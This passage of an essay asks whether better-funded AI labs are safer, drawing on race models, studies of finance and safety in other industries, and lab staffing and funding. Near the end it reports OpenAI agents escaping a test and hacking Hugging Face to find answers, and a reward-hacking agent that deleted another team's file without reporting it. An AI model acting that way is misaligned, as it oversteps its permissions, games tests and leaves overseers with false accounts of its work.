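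Slowing research may also cause less delay than one would expect. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff period by only 4.1 months, because the lab's total computing power doubles every six months. The delay from a small cut is even shorter if research already uses most of the computing power. Gan reads Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to something other than paying customers. On those figures, capability research would be the cheaper source even if customers could use all the computing power it freed.

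Gan's model has no prices, but a real lab loses revenue when it serves fewer customers. A lab with ample cash could accept this for a while, but a lab short of cash would probably protect its paying customers. It would then have to take the computing power for extra safety work from capability research, or skip that work.

### What bankruptcy would add

Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Gan included bankruptcy in their models of competition between labs. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, labs can't leave the race and can always buy more computing power. In Gan's models, each lab's computing power keeps doubling whether or not anyone pays for it. These models therefore can't be used to test whether a lab that is short of money takes reckless gambles.

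Gan's formula gives a rough idea of what survival pressure might add. Suppose each lab has a 2% chance of going bankrupt in every month before it finishes, and its rivals gain nothing if it does. The risk of bankruptcy then works like a higher discount rate, because the lab is less likely to survive to collect a later payoff. The required reduction in danger rises from about 8.3% to (3 × 2.25%) + 7.5%, or about 14.3%, so the labs are much less willing to wait.

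Enough funding to remove the risk of bankruptcy brings the figure back down to 8.3%. Even if more money made the labs perfectly patient, with r at zero, the figure would fall only to 7.5%, because the contest would remain. The 2% is invented, and Gan chose the strength of the contest to fit an assumed speed, so the exact sizes of these effects mean little. But as in the risk-shifting example, extra money makes the most difference to a lab that might otherwise fail.

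## Evidence from other industries on money and safety

Factories, airlines and mines have recorded their accidents for decades, so economists can check whether companies become more dangerous when they are short of money. They usually do, but prosperous companies also neglect safety when they are trying to meet a target or catch up with a rival.

### Injuries at work

The most thorough study is Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). They matched a government survey of injuries with the accounts of 2,251 American companies from 2002 to 2009. Employers in the sample reported about four injuries a year for every 100 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw expected companies to cut safety spending early when cash ran short, because a new machine guard costs money now and may not prevent an accident for years.

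When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, its injury rate the following year rose by 5.6% of the average. Debt that a company took on later had no such link with injuries, so accidents probably weren't causing the debt. Companies with more cash also had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years. Well-managed companies may tend to have both more cash and fewer accidents. The argument about runway depends on cash, so this finding weakens it somewhat.

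Companies choose how much to borrow, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three events that changed companies' finances for reasons unrelated to safety. The best of these was a tax holiday. In 2004, the American Jobs Creation Act let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. This gives a simple comparison:

effect of the windfall = change in injuries at companies with foreign profits − change at similar companies without them

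| Event | Workplaces it affected | Effect on the injury rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | 949, at companies with foreign profits | 2.4% lower | Statistically weak, especially within a single industry |
| Credit crunch, 2007–08 | 575, at companies with a lot of debt due within a year | 2.8% higher | Injury trends already differed before the crunch |
| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | 150 non-oil workplaces owned by oil producers | About 2% lower when the oil price doubled | Only 19 companies |

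These effects are small partly because the sums were small for the companies involved. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that extra cash flow worth 14.6% of a company's assets would cut injuries by 8% to 12%. The three events mostly affected different companies, so it is hard to think of one hidden cause to explain all three results.

The tax holiday reduced injuries most at companies with large debts. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that injuries fell by about 4% at a company whose debts equalled a quarter of its assets, and didn't fall at a company with no debt. This fits the worked example of risk-shifting, where extra cash mattered only when the company was close to financial trouble.

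It is less clear how the windfall reduced injuries. *Do Repatriation Tax Holidays Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chen and Zhang, 2018) found that companies spent at least some of it on social responsibility projects. But *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* (Dharmapala, Foley and Forbes, 2011) found that most of it went to shareholders. Even a large windfall may therefore leave little for safety.

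An older study by Filer and Golbe (2003) found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw object that its sample was small and that it counted the violations inspectors found rather than injuries. A company can put off maintenance and make a job more dangerous without breaking any rule.

### What happens when lenders take over

Lenders can also make a company more dangerous while making it financially safer. Aretz and colleagues found that lenders seemed to stop the most distressed hurricane-hit companies from gambling. But *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became less safe after companies broke their loan terms, because lenders gained more control and pressed the companies to cut costs. An investor who stops a struggling lab from making an extravagant bet might likewise push it to employ fewer testers.

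The effect of debt on safety may depend on how easily lenders can enforce repayment. Yang, Li and Wu (2023), in *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, found that manufacturers with more debt had more product failures in the United States but fewer in China. They argue that Chinese lenders find it harder to enforce their claims, so indebted companies there can keep investing in their factories. The two countries differ in many other ways, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a company cuts safety because it needs cash by a certain date. A lab with patient shareholders may not have such a deadline.

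### More cash and more reason to hurry

Mining may offer the most useful evidence for AI because it separates the effect of having more money from the effect of having more to gain from production. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more money to spend on safety, but it also loses more revenue for every hour it spends on safety instead of digging. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used swings in world prices to study American metal mines. Higher prices substantially increased both injuries and breaches of safety rules, but injuries fell when only a mine's cash flow increased.

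Supporters of abundant capital can point to the second result, since money did make mines safer when nothing else changed. But in an AI investment boom, investors give labs more money because they expect AI to be very valuable, and that expectation also makes a month's delay look like a bigger loss. The boom is therefore more like a rise in the price of copper than a gift of cash. The $36 billion gift to the invented lab would be closer to the pure cash case, but real labs rarely get money that way.

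Car factories have a similar problem. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry* finds that factories running closer to full capacity later had more recalls for manufacturing faults. A factory is usually busy because its cars are selling well.

### Airlines

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each one's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) the year before. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

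The link between profits and safety was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record over time. This comparison removes any lasting difference in the quality of management, which might otherwise explain both profits and safe flights. The main weakness is that profits don't rise and fall at random. For example, an airline whose margin drops because it has taken over a rival might have accidents because it is merging two sets of crews and procedures.

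The link between profits and accidents came mostly from the smaller airlines in the sample. For the largest airlines, Rose found no clear effect. In data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, the more profitable large airlines reported more of them, although a careful airline might report more honestly. Rose suggested that profits might matter less for large airlines because they can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely. Alphabet can also raise money easily, but no regulator checks its models as closely as the Federal Aviation Administration checks aircraft.

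Financial trouble also affects ordinary service. In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Phillips and Sertsios measured airlines' quality by lost baggage and late flights. Quality fell when airlines were in financial distress, then recovered somewhat once they entered bankruptcy. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court holds off its creditors, which may explain the recovery. Customers may therefore get the worst service while a company is still trying to avoid bankruptcy.

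### Product recalls

*Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that American companies with more debt, or a higher chance of failing, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more serious. To check whether money was the cause, the study also looked at two sudden drops in whole industries' cash flow, and at companies that happened to have a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began, and found the same pattern in both cases.

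Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger because somebody has to notice the fault and decide to act. A company short of cash has a reason to put off an expensive recall, so the study might understate how many more faults such companies have. But regulators might look harder at companies they know to be in financial trouble, which would lead the study to overstate the difference.

*Product Recalls, Resource Reallocation, and Contagion along the Supply Chain* (2013), an early draft by the same researchers, examined 816 recalls of cars, food, drugs, medical devices and consumer goods from 2006 to 2010. Shareholders lost an average of $286 million around each announcement, so companies had a strong reason to avoid recalls. Even so, companies with a larger share of their market had more of them. The draft attributes this to market power, since a dominant company can let quality slip without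 losing many customers. In several models of the AI race, a large lead lets a lab be more careful, but the recall data suggest that it might also let a lab be careless.

### Toxic emissions

Pollution is closer to the danger from AI in one important way, because most of the people it harms are neither customers nor employees. In *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Xu and Kim (2022) studied the toxic chemicals that American factories released from 1990 to 2014. Treating or recycling waste costs more than dumping it, and the factories released about 65% of their toxic waste directly into the environment.

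Xu and Kim used three events that made money easier to get: the 2004 tax holiday, a rise in the value of property that companies could borrow against, and a temporary rise in share prices when mutual funds received more money to invest. Emissions fell by 8% to 18% afterwards, with an average of about 14%. The study's main weakness is that factories report their own emissions, often as estimates. It also isn't fully independent of Cohn and Wardlaw's work, because both use the tax holiday, so anything else that affected companies with foreign profits after 2004 could distort both.

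The harm to the public was much larger than the saving to the company. Xu and Kim estimate that companies short of funds spent 14% less on controlling pollution, which saved the average company about $7.1 million a year. They put the damage at $428 million, using an official estimate that each dollar saved costs the public $60. A modest loan could have prevented that damage, but the company had little reason to borrow.

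Newer research supports the main finding. Gong and Wang (2023), in *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance*, studied state laws that made it easier for companies to borrow by strengthening lenders' claims on certain assets. Companies that could borrow more easily then released fewer toxic chemicals. This is consistent with the finding that debt is associated with injuries, since access to credit gives a company financial flexibility that existing debt reduces. *Do financial constraints curb firms' efforts to control pollution?* finds that companies in China that were short of money did less to clean up their waste gas.

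The effect of a cash shortage on pollution depended on regulation. Xu and Kim found that factories released about 30% less pollution in areas where the air was bad enough to trigger stricter rules. Companies short of cash moved their clean-up spending to those areas and polluted more where the rules were looser. A cash shortage also had a larger effect on small polluters, which regulators watch less. Frontier labs are large but lightly regulated, so it is hard to say whether they resemble the large polluters or the small ones.

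### When prosperous companies cut corners

Companies that aren't short of money can still feel they need a little more. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) studied 868 companies, comparing those that just met stock analysts' profit forecasts with those that missed or easily beat them. About one worker in 24 was hurt each year at the companies that just met forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts to meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After allowing for other differences between the companies, the gap in injury rates was between 5% and 15%.

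These companies gave employees more work and cut spending that managers could easily reduce, probably including some training and maintenance. The gap in injuries was smaller where unions were strong and where injuries raised the company's insurance premiums more. The study's main weakness is that companies that narrowly meet their forecasts may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. Still, a general shortage of money can't easily explain why companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries.

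Peter Madsen found a similar pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were most likely to have an accident when their profits were close to their target. For every 10% that profits were above or below the target, an accident was 7% less likely, according to BYU, Madsen's university. This partly conflicts with Rose, who found more accidents at less profitable airlines. The two studies cover different periods and ask slightly different questions, but together they suggest that being close to a target may be as dangerous as being short of money. A lab that is one good model away from first place is also close to a target, however much money it has.

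Analysts can do good as well as harm. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, partly because those companies invested more in safety. A lab that sells shares to the public might therefore face more scrutiny as well as more pressure at the end of each quarter.

Managers can also feel pressure to protect their own jobs. Courts in some American states have made it easier for a company to stop a departing executive from joining a rival, on the grounds that the executive would inevitably use its secrets. This leaves executives with fewer other jobs to go to. Kang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, found that toxic emissions rose at companies based in those states, especially where the chief executive was in danger of being fired. These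 companies had no less money than before, and their profits improved.

In *Why "Good" Firms Do Bad Things*, Yuri Mishina and colleagues (2010) found that large American manufacturers in the 1990s were more likely to act illegally when they were performing unusually well, compared with either their own goals or investors' expectations. They suggested that managers feared they couldn't sustain that performance, or had become overconfident. The study could count only the offences that authorities discovered, and authorities may look more closely at successful companies.

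### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing is a well-known case of a rich company that hurried because of a rival. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul plane. The following summer American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing had been considering a new plane, but decided instead to put larger engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, because this would be quicker and cheaper.

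The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if such training was needed. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

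Boeing wasn't short of money when two of its 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. It made a profit of more than $10 billion in 2018, and between 2013 and early 2019 it spent about $43 billion buying back its own shares. It kept the 737 MAX in service after the first crash. In its final report on the crashes (2020), the US House transportation committee blamed pressure to compete with Airbus, among other causes, and said this pressure led to cost-cutting and tight schedules.

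The money went to shareholders and never reached the engineers, who did have to work within tight budgets. A supporter of abundant capital could make this point in reply, but it seriously weakens their own argument, because managers decide who gets the money and a company can be rich while its safety staff are short of it. BP was also one of the most profitable companies in the world in 2005, when an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the explosion as an example of cost-cutting because investigators partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve.

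The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than a second sensor or simulator training would have. So even a company that would have to pay for much of the damage may skip safety measures if it thinks an accident is unlikely and its rival is ahead.

### What banks do with a profitable business

Banking researchers theorise that success might make a company careful because it has more to lose. A bank's licence is valuable if the bank can expect good profits for years, and its owners lose those profits if it fails. Michael Keeley tested this theory in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990). American banks had long been protected from competition, which made their licences valuable. Keeley found that the large banks with the most market power kept more of their own capital to absorb losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which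 suggests that depositors thought them safer. As competition increased, the licences lost value and banks took more risk.

Keeley's finding gives more support to having fewer labs than to having richer ones, because the banks' value came from weak competition rather than from investors' money. A lab with $50 billion in cash and four close rivals has no protected source of profit. The finding relies on comparing banks that may have differed in other ways, such as how well their managers ran them.

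Before the financial crisis of 2008, many very profitable banks bought risky new financial products. Natalya Martynova, Lev Ratnovski and Razvan Vlahu offered an explanation in *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (2020). In their model, a bank has a safe main business and can also borrow to make a risky side investment. A more profitable bank has more to lose, but lenders will also lend it more, so it can take a much larger risk.

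Suppose a side investment earns 2% of the amount borrowed with a probability of 95%, and otherwise destroys the bank:

owners' expected gain = (0.95 × profit on the side investment) − (0.05 × value of the main business)

A bank whose main business is worth 10 can borrow 20, so the investment would earn 0.4 if it worked. The owners expect a gain of (0.95 × 0.4) − (0.05 × 10) = −0.12, so they turn it down. A bank whose main business is worth 20 can borrow 60 and would earn 1.2. Its owners expect a gain of (0.95 × 1.2) − (0.05 × 20) = 0.14, so they accept. The richer bank takes the risk because it can borrow three times as much as the other bank but would lose only twice as much if the investment failed.

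Something similar could happen at a lab, because a chip supplier will sign a much larger contract with a lab whose products already sell well. That lab has more to lose from a disaster, but it can also afford to train a more dangerous model than a poorer lab could. Which effect is larger depends on how much of its success the lab risks on the next model.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

All these studies concern harms that happen often enough to measure. American workplaces have more than 3.5 million injuries and illnesses a year, so a manager who cuts the safety budget may see the result in next year's figures. Fatal airline accidents are much rarer, and Rose had to combine them with other accidents to measure anything precisely, even with 30 years of data. There is no series of AI catastrophes to study, so a lab could halve its testing and look just as safe for years. It would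 also be hard for a lab to show its investors the benefit of doubling its testing.

Companies also pay for part of the harm in these industries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that an additional injury costs a company about $99,000, much of it because workers want higher pay for dangerous jobs. This gives a company with spare cash a reason to spend it on safety. A lab would pay for only a tiny part of a catastrophe that killed many people, so it could easily spend its spare cash on other things. The pollution studies are more encouraging, because companies cleaned up when they had money even though most of the benefit went to strangers. But those companies faced fines and lawsuits if they polluted too much. Xu and Kim found that money had the largest effect where enforcement was weak. If that holds for AI, a shortage of money could be particularly harmful at a lab that nobody is checking.

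The biggest difference between AI labs and other industries may be that other industries know which safety measures to buy. After three fatal accidents at one plant, the aluminium company Alcoa spent $4 million there in 1988 on safety improvements. It also limited forklifts on one production floor to four miles an hour. An oil company can replace a steel cable with a synthetic one that recoils less if it snaps. A lab worried that its model might be hiding its aims can't buy a comparable fix. It can pay for research, but it may spend a lot and still not know whether the model is safe. Money should therefore produce safety less reliably at a lab than at a factory. This makes giving up a release more important, because it requires no new invention.

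The comparison is better for the everyday harms of AI, such as bad medical advice, leaked personal data and software with security holes. Users notice many of these harms and can sue, and labs already know some ways to prevent them. A lab that runs short of money will probably get worse at preventing them, much as struggling airlines lost more bags. A good record on such problems doesn't show that a lab is also careful about catastrophes, since an oil company can have very few slips and falls and still put off replacing a critical valve.

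Even if the results did carry over to catastrophic risk, the effect would be modest. If easier funding cut the chance of an AI catastrophe by 14%, as it cut toxic emissions, a 10% chance would fall to 8.6%. That reduction would be well worth having. But when the mines had extra cash, they also had a stronger reason to hurry, and injuries went up.

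## Whether well-funded labs spend more on safety and outside research

American factories released fewer toxic chemicals when they could raise money more easily. If labs behave the same way, their safety spending should have grown with their funding. It almost certainly has, but the labs publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. A lab's safety budget can also grow more slowly than its total spending.

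### Amounts, shares and computing time

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion a year on computing power and uses $100 million of it for safety:

safety share = safety spending ÷ total spending = 0.1 ÷ 1 = 10%

Suppose a lab spends $1 billion in one year, including $100 million on safety. The next year it spends $4 billion, including $200 million on safety. The safety team's budget has doubled, but its share of spending has fallen from 10% to 5%. After another year of the same growth, the team has $400 million out of $16 billion, or 2.5%. Fourfold growth in total spending is realistic, since Anthropic's spending on computing power is rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

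Whether the amount spent on safety or its share of the lab's budget matters more depends on the work. A team studying how a model represents a lie can probably get further with $400 million than with $100 million, whatever the rest of the lab spends. But the cost of monitoring AI agents for bad behaviour grows with the number of agents. If a lab runs ten times as many agents but only doubles its monitoring, it can check a fifth as much of what each one does. The share also matters if more capable AI systems are harder to make safe, as they are in some versions of Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's model.

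More money doesn't always buy more computing time. A lab can hire ten more safety researchers within months and still have no spare chips for them to use.

### What is known about safety staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly counted 373 full-time safety staff at four labs, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them and xAI two or three. Days after the article appeared, news broke that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. It would need almost 200 more safety staff to keep the same share of its staff in safety.

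*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gave a much smaller number for OpenAI. It listed 15 people there and 30 at Google DeepMind, out of 604 technical safety staff in the whole field. OpenAI probably hired some people between the two counts, but most of the difference likely comes from how safety staff were defined. The 2025 count covered only people working full-time on technical safety research and estimated their number partly from what each lab published. A wider count can include people who block dangerous requests, investigate misuse or write policies.

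The labs could easily settle whether better-funded companies spend more on safety by disclosing their spending and staffing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies to list their technical safety teams, say which worked on current products and which on longer-term research, and count each person once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, reporting more than ten people working on product safety.

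Product safety differs from longer-term research in that it can pay for itself. Businesses don't want an agent that leaks their customers' data or fakes the results of software tests, so a lab has commercial reasons to fix both problems. Research into whether a future model might hide its aims is less likely to win customers, so it depends more on the lab having money to spare. A lab could therefore double its safety budget and spend the whole increase on things its customers were already asking for.

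Publications offer another way to estimate how much of labs' research is safety work. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that OpenAI compared better with its rivals than its reputation would suggest, and that it was improving. However, the analysis used an index of papers for DeepMind and posts on company websites for OpenAI and Anthropic, which aren't really comparable. Labs may also publish safety work more readily than research that would help their competitors, so safety's share of their publications could be much higher than its share of their spending.

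Job advertisements are only a rough guide to where the labs are growing, because one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose in a year from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic, and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

There is apparently no published total for any leading lab's safety spending. If OpenAI's 200 safety staff cost $1 million each per year, the total would be $200 million, less than half a percent of the $45 billion in cash the company expected to burn in 2026. Computing power for safety work could easily cost more than the staff, and OpenAI's best-known safety team had trouble getting it.

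### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, about six months after Microsoft had reportedly agreed to invest another $10 billion in the company. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July.

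This promise was less generous than it sounded, because 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023 is a fixed amount and the company was growing fast. If its computing power tripled every year, that amount would be 0.7% of the total by July 2026 (20% ÷ 27). OpenAI also never made clear whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year, as one person told Fortune, according to Quartz.

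The team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, used a weak AI model to supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, the resulting model usually performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which was better than its supervisor but well below what GPT-4 could do.

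About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that its computing budget never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the figure at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about their priorities, "until we finally reached a breaking point", OODA Loop reported. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team that month, less than a year into its four-year plan. Fortune reported in August 2024 that more safety researchers had left since, including the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman.

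OpenAI later said that it was keeping its promise and that the 20% was for safety work across the whole company. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and the 20% together. The wider definition makes the promise much easier to keep, because the 20% could then include computing power that OpenAI would have used anyway to stop customers misusing its products.

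Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have left unhappy. A new team might also have been unable to make good use of 20% of the company's chips, but that wouldn't explain why OpenAI refused much smaller requests. The company had plenty of new money at the time, but ChatGPT's rapid growth had left it short of chips. More money would have helped the team only if OpenAI's leaders had been willing to put the team's work ahead of customers and new models.

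### How OpenAI organises safety work now

When OpenAI answered the Index survey in 2026, it had several safety teams under Johannes Heidecke, who led Safety Systems, and Mia Glaese, who led Alignment. The teams' work included interpreting what happens inside models, testing for dangerous abilities and preventing models from scheming. Heidecke's departure became public in July, when OpenAI put one executive in charge of both research and safety (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, called this the latest in a long line of safety departures and closed teams.

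The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

The merger could help safety researchers by bringing them closer to the people who control the chips. It could also leave no senior leader whose main job is to argue for safety when it conflicts with speed. That could be a serious problem if, as Cyert and March's theory holds, departments get spare resources by bargaining for them.

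In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its use of computing power, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). If that overhead applied to everything OpenAI ran, monitoring would use about 17% of the total (0.2 ÷ 1.2), close to the share OpenAI had promised Superalignment. The overhead probably applies to much less, and monitoring today's models is different from researching how to control smarter ones.

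In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the test's answers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this as one reason for stronger safeguards, along with early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI had raised enormous sums months before either event, so the hack and the evidence about Astra seem to have been the immediate reasons for the extra monitoring, rather than new money.

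Changes since then have been mixed. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that labs should be run like nuclear plants. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a process that isolates models during research, monitors their use by staff, and adds safeguards against misuse when customers get access.

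### Money for outside research

Labs also fund outside researchers, though their early grants were small compared with OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2026, which is about $10 million every two hours. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, announced a safety fund of just over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists. That December, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, announced $10 million in Superalignment grants, including fellowships for graduate students.

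Far more researchers want funding than these grants can support. The Future of Life Institute reported that OpenAI's $2 million programme for research on AI and mental health received more than 1,000 applications, so the programme had less than $2,000 per application.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has promised much more, with an initial commitment of $25 billion shared between health research and what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within 12 months. The resilience work, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. If a tenth of the first $1 billion went to safety, that would be almost ten times the Frontier Model Forum's original fund.

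Anthropic's shares could pay for even more. All seven of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, according to *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a wiki page. But much of this may go to causes other than AI safety, and the money won't be available until they sell the shares.

| Source | Amount | Paid or pledged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, for health and AI resilience | $25 billion | Pledged |
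| First part of the OpenAI Foundation's money | At least $1 billion | Pledged for the year to March 2027 |
| Anthropic's co-founders, for any cause | 80% of their shares | Pledged |
| Frontier Model Forum's safety fund | Just over $10 million | Announced in 2023 |
| OpenAI's mental-health research grants | $2 million | Budgeted, with funded projects under way |
| Gifts from lab employees to the evaluator Transluce | 38% of its 2025 revenue | Paid |

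The biggest sums in the table are promises, and the payments outsiders can confirm are tiny by comparison. The donors may still keep their promises, but the $25 billion isn't evidence that wealthy labs have already paid for safety, especially since part of it is for curing diseases.

### What outside researchers depend on

Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. The donors attached no conditions, and the labs themselves gave nothing. Transluce bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a lab from evaluating that lab's systems.

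In November 2026, OpenAI named four outside groups to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce had received money from OpenAI employees and five times as much from employees of OpenAI's closest rival, so people could suspect it of being too kind to OpenAI or too harsh. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes, which should help.

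Critics think rules like these miss some of the pressure on evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI. The standard doesn't cover pending job offers, for example, and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves his sister's AI company and sets up an evaluator with money from her main investor's charity. While he is testing the company's model, she offers him a job at four times his salary. The man also worries that he would lose access to the company's models if he reported a bad result.

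The example is invented, and a gap in the rules doesn't prove that any evaluator has softened its findings. But the concern also applies beyond evaluators. The United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times reported that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*).

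A fall in AI share prices would also threaten funding for outside research. Suppose a founder with $10 billion in shares gives away 2% of them each year, or $200 million. If the shares lose 60% of their value, the same 2% is worth $80 million, but the researchers who rely on it still have to pay their staff. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is also in OpenAI shares. Transluce is less exposed, since halving the gifts from lab employees would reduce its revenue by 19%.

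Labs would probably have less to spend on their own safety teams at the same time as their employees had less to give away. Other donors might also lose interest if a crash made warnings about powerful AI look like part of the hype. Donors could reduce the risk to research groups by selling some shares while prices are high and giving the groups several years of funding at once.

The case for holding several years of funding is arguably stronger for outside research groups than for the labs. An evaluator with three years of cash can publish a result that annoys its donors. It also has no rival model to beat, so there is less reason to expect it to spend the money on going faster.

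### Whether richer labs have better safety records

If more money makes labs safer, richer labs should also get better safety results. The newest Safety Index, from July 2026, covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in AI development in 2023, collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 measures, such as how companies test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

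| Company | Grade | Score | Part of a larger business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | No |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | No |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Alphabet |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Meta's social networks |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | Alibaba |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The two highest-scoring companies have raised far more than small developers such as Mistral, which fits the claim that money pays for safety. But Alphabet and Meta scored lower than OpenAI, even though they are much more financially secure. None of the nine companies got better than a D+ for its plans to deal with existential risks.

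Comparing averages doesn't support a conclusion about money either, because the result reverses when one company switches groups. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, which have large profitable businesses behind them, average 1.40, and the other six average 1.21. If xAI moves into the first group because it now belongs to SpaceX, that group averages 1.21 and the remaining five average 1.32.

Openness also raises a company's score on the Index. The five companies that answered its survey ranked above the four that didn't. Some of the low scorers may do more safety work than they report, but outsiders have no reason to trust a company that reports nothing.

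Another approach is to compare each lab with itself over time, as Rose did with airlines. OpenAI announced $110 billion in new investment between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, but its grade fell from C+ to C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. These findings count against the idea that growing wealth reliably makes labs safer, though the grades aren't perfectly comparable because the new edition added measures for military use and major safety incidents.

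### How often the models cheat

The Index rates companies mostly on what they do and publish, while the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, tests their models. One of its tests measures reward hacking, which is when an AI agent cheats to appear successful. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store but deleted a large file that another team was still using, and then didn't report it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version five times.

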